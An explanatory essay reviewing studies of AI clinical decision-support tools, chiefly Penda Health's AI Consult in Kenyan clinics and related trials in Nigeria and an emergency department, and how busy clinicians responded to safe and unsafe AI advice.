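A clinic could avoid some of this by doing part of the check before the visit. Whoever weighs the child could also count his breaths, ask about allergies, and enter the results while the family waits. This would save the clinician time and give the software a more complete record. The work would still take someone's time, so a clinic with no assistant would gain little.

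Even detailed records can be hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three hospitals in which trained reviewers agreed on when sepsis had begun in only 36% of cases. The panel should not treat a blank field as a "no", because on a partly paper record "not recorded" could also mean that nobody asked or that the answer is on a card at home.

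A guideline passage can also be accurate but wrong for a particular clinic. The US quality measure that Nguyen and colleagues discuss calls for blood cultures, repeated lactate tests and a set volume of intravenous fluid for some patients with sepsis. But in a trial in Africa, aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths. Nguyen and colleagues note that the risk depends partly on how closely staff can monitor patients. A clinician who checked the AI's advice against the US measure would find that they matched, and could miss this risk. The panel would also need to show what kind of facility the guideline assumes and what to do when a test is unavailable.

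*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* says that clinicians in richer settings can check AI output with further tests or a specialist's opinion, while those in poorer countries often lack the data to confirm a diagnosis. It concludes that explanations are especially important there. But an explanation can't replace a missing test result. If a child has a fever, the result of a rapid malaria test may help the clinician judge the recommendation more than anything else the software could display.

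## What happened when busy clinics used AI recommendations

Penda Health, the company that runs the 16 clinics in the Kenyan trial, learned how to display AI advice largely by trying it out on its own staff. Its clinics are open day and night and together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* recounts one of Njeri's visits. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. This is a good example of independent review, because the advice led her to examine the boy and get her own evidence. She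 finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

### How AI Consult works

Penda calls the tool AI Consult. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer have to request advice.

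The new version runs in the background. When a clinician fills in an important field of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Penda's instructions to the model summarise the relevant guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of problems for each colour.

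| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open the advice |
| Red | A critical safety problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, she can leave her plan exactly as it was.

During Penda's 2025 study, the software responded about seven or eight times per visit, but most responses didn't interrupt anyone. Between 35% and 45% of visits began with a red alert in at least one field, so a clinician seeing five or six patients an hour would get a red alert for about two patients. If each alert took 1.5 minutes to review, she would spend about three minutes an hour reviewing red alerts.

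### Too many alerts, too late

Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often told the patient the next steps and were uncomfortable changing them. But with earlier checks, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another red alert, and so on.

Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. The requests for missing details were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required Penda's clinicians to drastically change how they took notes, so the company relaxed the standard. The green tick was a late addition, and without it clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

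The worst delays appeared only in live use, when many clinicians used the tool at once and responses became too slow to arrive in time. Penda discovered this by sitting in on visits, then rewrote the code until responses took less than three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when even an instant response was too late, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

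### Clinicians left many alerts unresolved until Penda coached them

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software checked the notes and stored its responses without showing them. This let Korom and colleagues count the visits in both groups where the final response in any category was still red.

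At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and then started a coaching campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and staff discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician how often she left visits in red and how she ranked among her peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% with AI and stayed at about 40% without it. The faster responses probably also contributed to the drop.

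A clinician's score on this measure improves when she clears an alert by removing an antibiotic, whether she thought about the guideline or removed it only because the box was red. By the end, clinicians in the best-scoring tenth left no visits in red, which could mean excellent care or complete obedience to the alerts.

The share of visits that began in red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. This is a better sign that clinicians learned something. Those with AI were avoiding problems before any alert appeared, although some may only have learned what to type to avoid alerts.

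The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. To assess the care, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

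These are relative reductions. After coaching began, AI prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies that about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it contained such an error. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red, so a clinician who stopped checking after a green tick would miss many problems.

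The physicians who rated the visits judged only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it increases the value of a test with less company involvement.

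The tool also seemed to lengthen visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. The gap was largest in visits where the software gave many responses, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with its advice.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues began their trial on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. It included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

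The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a likely range from 45% lower to 8% higher (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, range 0.55 to 1.08).

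The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the AI group would have more failures overall even if the tool reduced them at every clinic.

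| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 28 of 1,200 (2.3%) |

Results with AI are better in each clinic but worse in total, because most patients treated with AI attend the clinic with more failures. The adjusted figure largely removes this problem, so it is the better guide to the tool's effect. The individual estimates also favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.

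Even the adjusted difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that improve without treatment, so better decisions may barely change the results.

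An expert panel of Kenyan family physicians again judged that clinicians wrote better notes with AI, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But antibiotic prescribing did not clearly improve. Clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% of feverish patients with AI and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra 3.4 minutes seen in the earlier study had almost disappeared. Clinicians may have become quicker at handling alerts or put less effort into them. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

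### A thousand red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and how clinicians responded. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The published flow chart lets readers break these responses down by the quality of the advice.

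| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Clinicians showed some judgment, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice outright compared with 22% of the safe advice. But they followed the other 60% of the unsafe advice at least partly, and they were about as likely to follow unsafe advice fully (21%) as safe advice (20%). The percentages for unsafe advice are rough because there were only 42 unsafe alerts. Clinicians who partly followed an unsafe alert may also have taken only its harmless suggestions.

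Clinicians ignored 206 safe alerts and at least partly followed 25 unsafe ones. The first number is larger mainly because far more of the alerts were safe. Clinicians who got an unsafe alert were still more likely to follow at least part of it than to reject it.

The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. These included 214 of the 232 cases in which clinicians ignored the advice, 487 of the 573 in which they partly followed it, and only 15 of the 195 in which they fully followed it. These judgments may be too harsh, because the panel worked from records and clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. A clinician would be right to ignore the kind of alert described in the earlier survey, where one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

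The panel's figures are also slightly puzzling. Clinicians ignored 26 alerts that the panel had not rated as safe, but the panel considered only 18 decisions to ignore advice justified. So in at least eight cases, the panel had not rated the advice as safe but still did not consider the clinician justified in ignoring it.

The first version of AI Consult performed worse. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115, and in 67 of those, the advice appeared in the final notes. The tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

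Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate of unsafe advice was close to the 7.8% found later, the chance of finding none in 100 random cases would be less than one in 1,000. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably had different standards. A clinic that relies on its own audits could be reassured too easily.

### When doctors examined the same patients

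A physician who reads a record can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by also having a doctor examine every patient.

The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who train for three years and are sometimes the main provider at a rural clinic. Each worker saw a patient, drafted a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient independently, so the workers' plans did not affect anyone's care. The doctor later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

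The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, though reporting one meant extra paperwork. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the share in the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

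Academic physicians who only read the notes saw a larger improvement. For 59 selected patients, the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of only four points, which could again be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and the academic physicians may have had a better grasp of the long-term risks. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about both Penda studies, which also relied on physicians reading notes.

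Abaluck and colleagues also judged each recommendation against the examining doctor's plan. The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. The table gives separate rates for how often they followed recommendations that would have moved their plan closer to the doctor's and ones that would have moved it further away.

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
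|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including requests for more history or examination | 37% | 34% |

The workers were fairly good at choosing among recommendations about prescriptions and advice, but their choices about tests were little better than chance. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard because a recommendation can differ from it and still be reasonable.

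In one case, the AI advised a worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right. But a record of this change would look like a response to the advice, even though the worker had done the opposite.

These workers had some advantages over clinicians in a crowded clinic. The researchers had trained them to treat the AI's advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. But the workers also knew their plans would not affect the patient, so they may have taken less care.

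### Doctors who stopped opening the software

AI Consult checks every visit whether or not the clinician asks, but SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, helped only if doctors opened it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine evaluation that followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in a busy emergency department, where one of two parallel units had the software.

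Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% of patients after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also have become more crowded as shifts went on, or doctors may have had more patients whose plans were already settled. Fatigue during a shift doesn't easily explain the fall over four weeks. The novelty may have faded, or doctors may have decided the software wasn't worth the time. Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors had little visible benefit from using it.

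Doctors were selective about when they opened the software. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so some doctors may have sensibly kept it for cases where they wanted help. A doctor loses little by skipping the software because a case is simple, but if she skips it because she is exhausted, she may miss the advice when she most needs it.

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20 evaluations and found that successful adoption depended more consistently on fitting the software into clinicians' work and involving clinicians than on the software's accuracy alone. The evidence is limited, though, because only eight of the evaluations tested the software live or prospectively.

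### Neglect and acceptance under load

An overloaded clinician may accept bad advice without checking it to save time, but she may also ignore good advice for the same reason. Closing an alert and carrying on is quicker than looking again at a child's breathing, ordering another test or explaining a new plan to his mother.

Penda's reviewers thought that following red alerts from AI Consult might have prevented two deaths in the 2025 study. In the study's first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which several red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain, was in the group without AI. During that visit, the software recorded several red alerts about the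 heart and lungs but did not show them to the clinician.

None of these studies measured whether clinicians examined the basis for the advice. Penda's records show whether a clinician acknowledged an alert and changed her notes. SHAKED's records show whether a doctor opened the software, and the Nigerian researchers compared plans.

How often clinicians followed good and bad advice provides some indirect evidence of whether they reviewed it. If they had ignored its content, they should have followed both equally often. Penda's clinicians followed at least part of 78% of the safe alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones, so at least some of them were exercising judgment. In Kano, the rates were 37% and 34%. But even a large gap doesn't prove that clinicians examined the basis for the advice, because they can reject a strange suggestion at a glance.

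The studies also provide little evidence about how the number of waiting patients affects these responses. SHAKED's figures on hours worked are the most relevant, but they show whether doctors looked at the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Penda could investigate this by using its own records to compare responses to safe and unsafe alerts in quiet and busy hours. It would need many more expert ratings because unsafe alerts are rare.

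Until someone does this, a clinic that pushes its staff to act on more alerts is taking a risk. If Penda had persuaded its clinicians to act on all 1,000 red alerts, they would have acted on 206 more safe alerts and 17 more unsafe ones, or about 12 safe alerts for each unsafe one. Patients would probably have been better off, unless acting on an unsafe alert did, on average, more than 12 times as much harm as acting on a safe one prevented. A wrong dose of insulin could do that much harm, though an unnecessary urine test would not.
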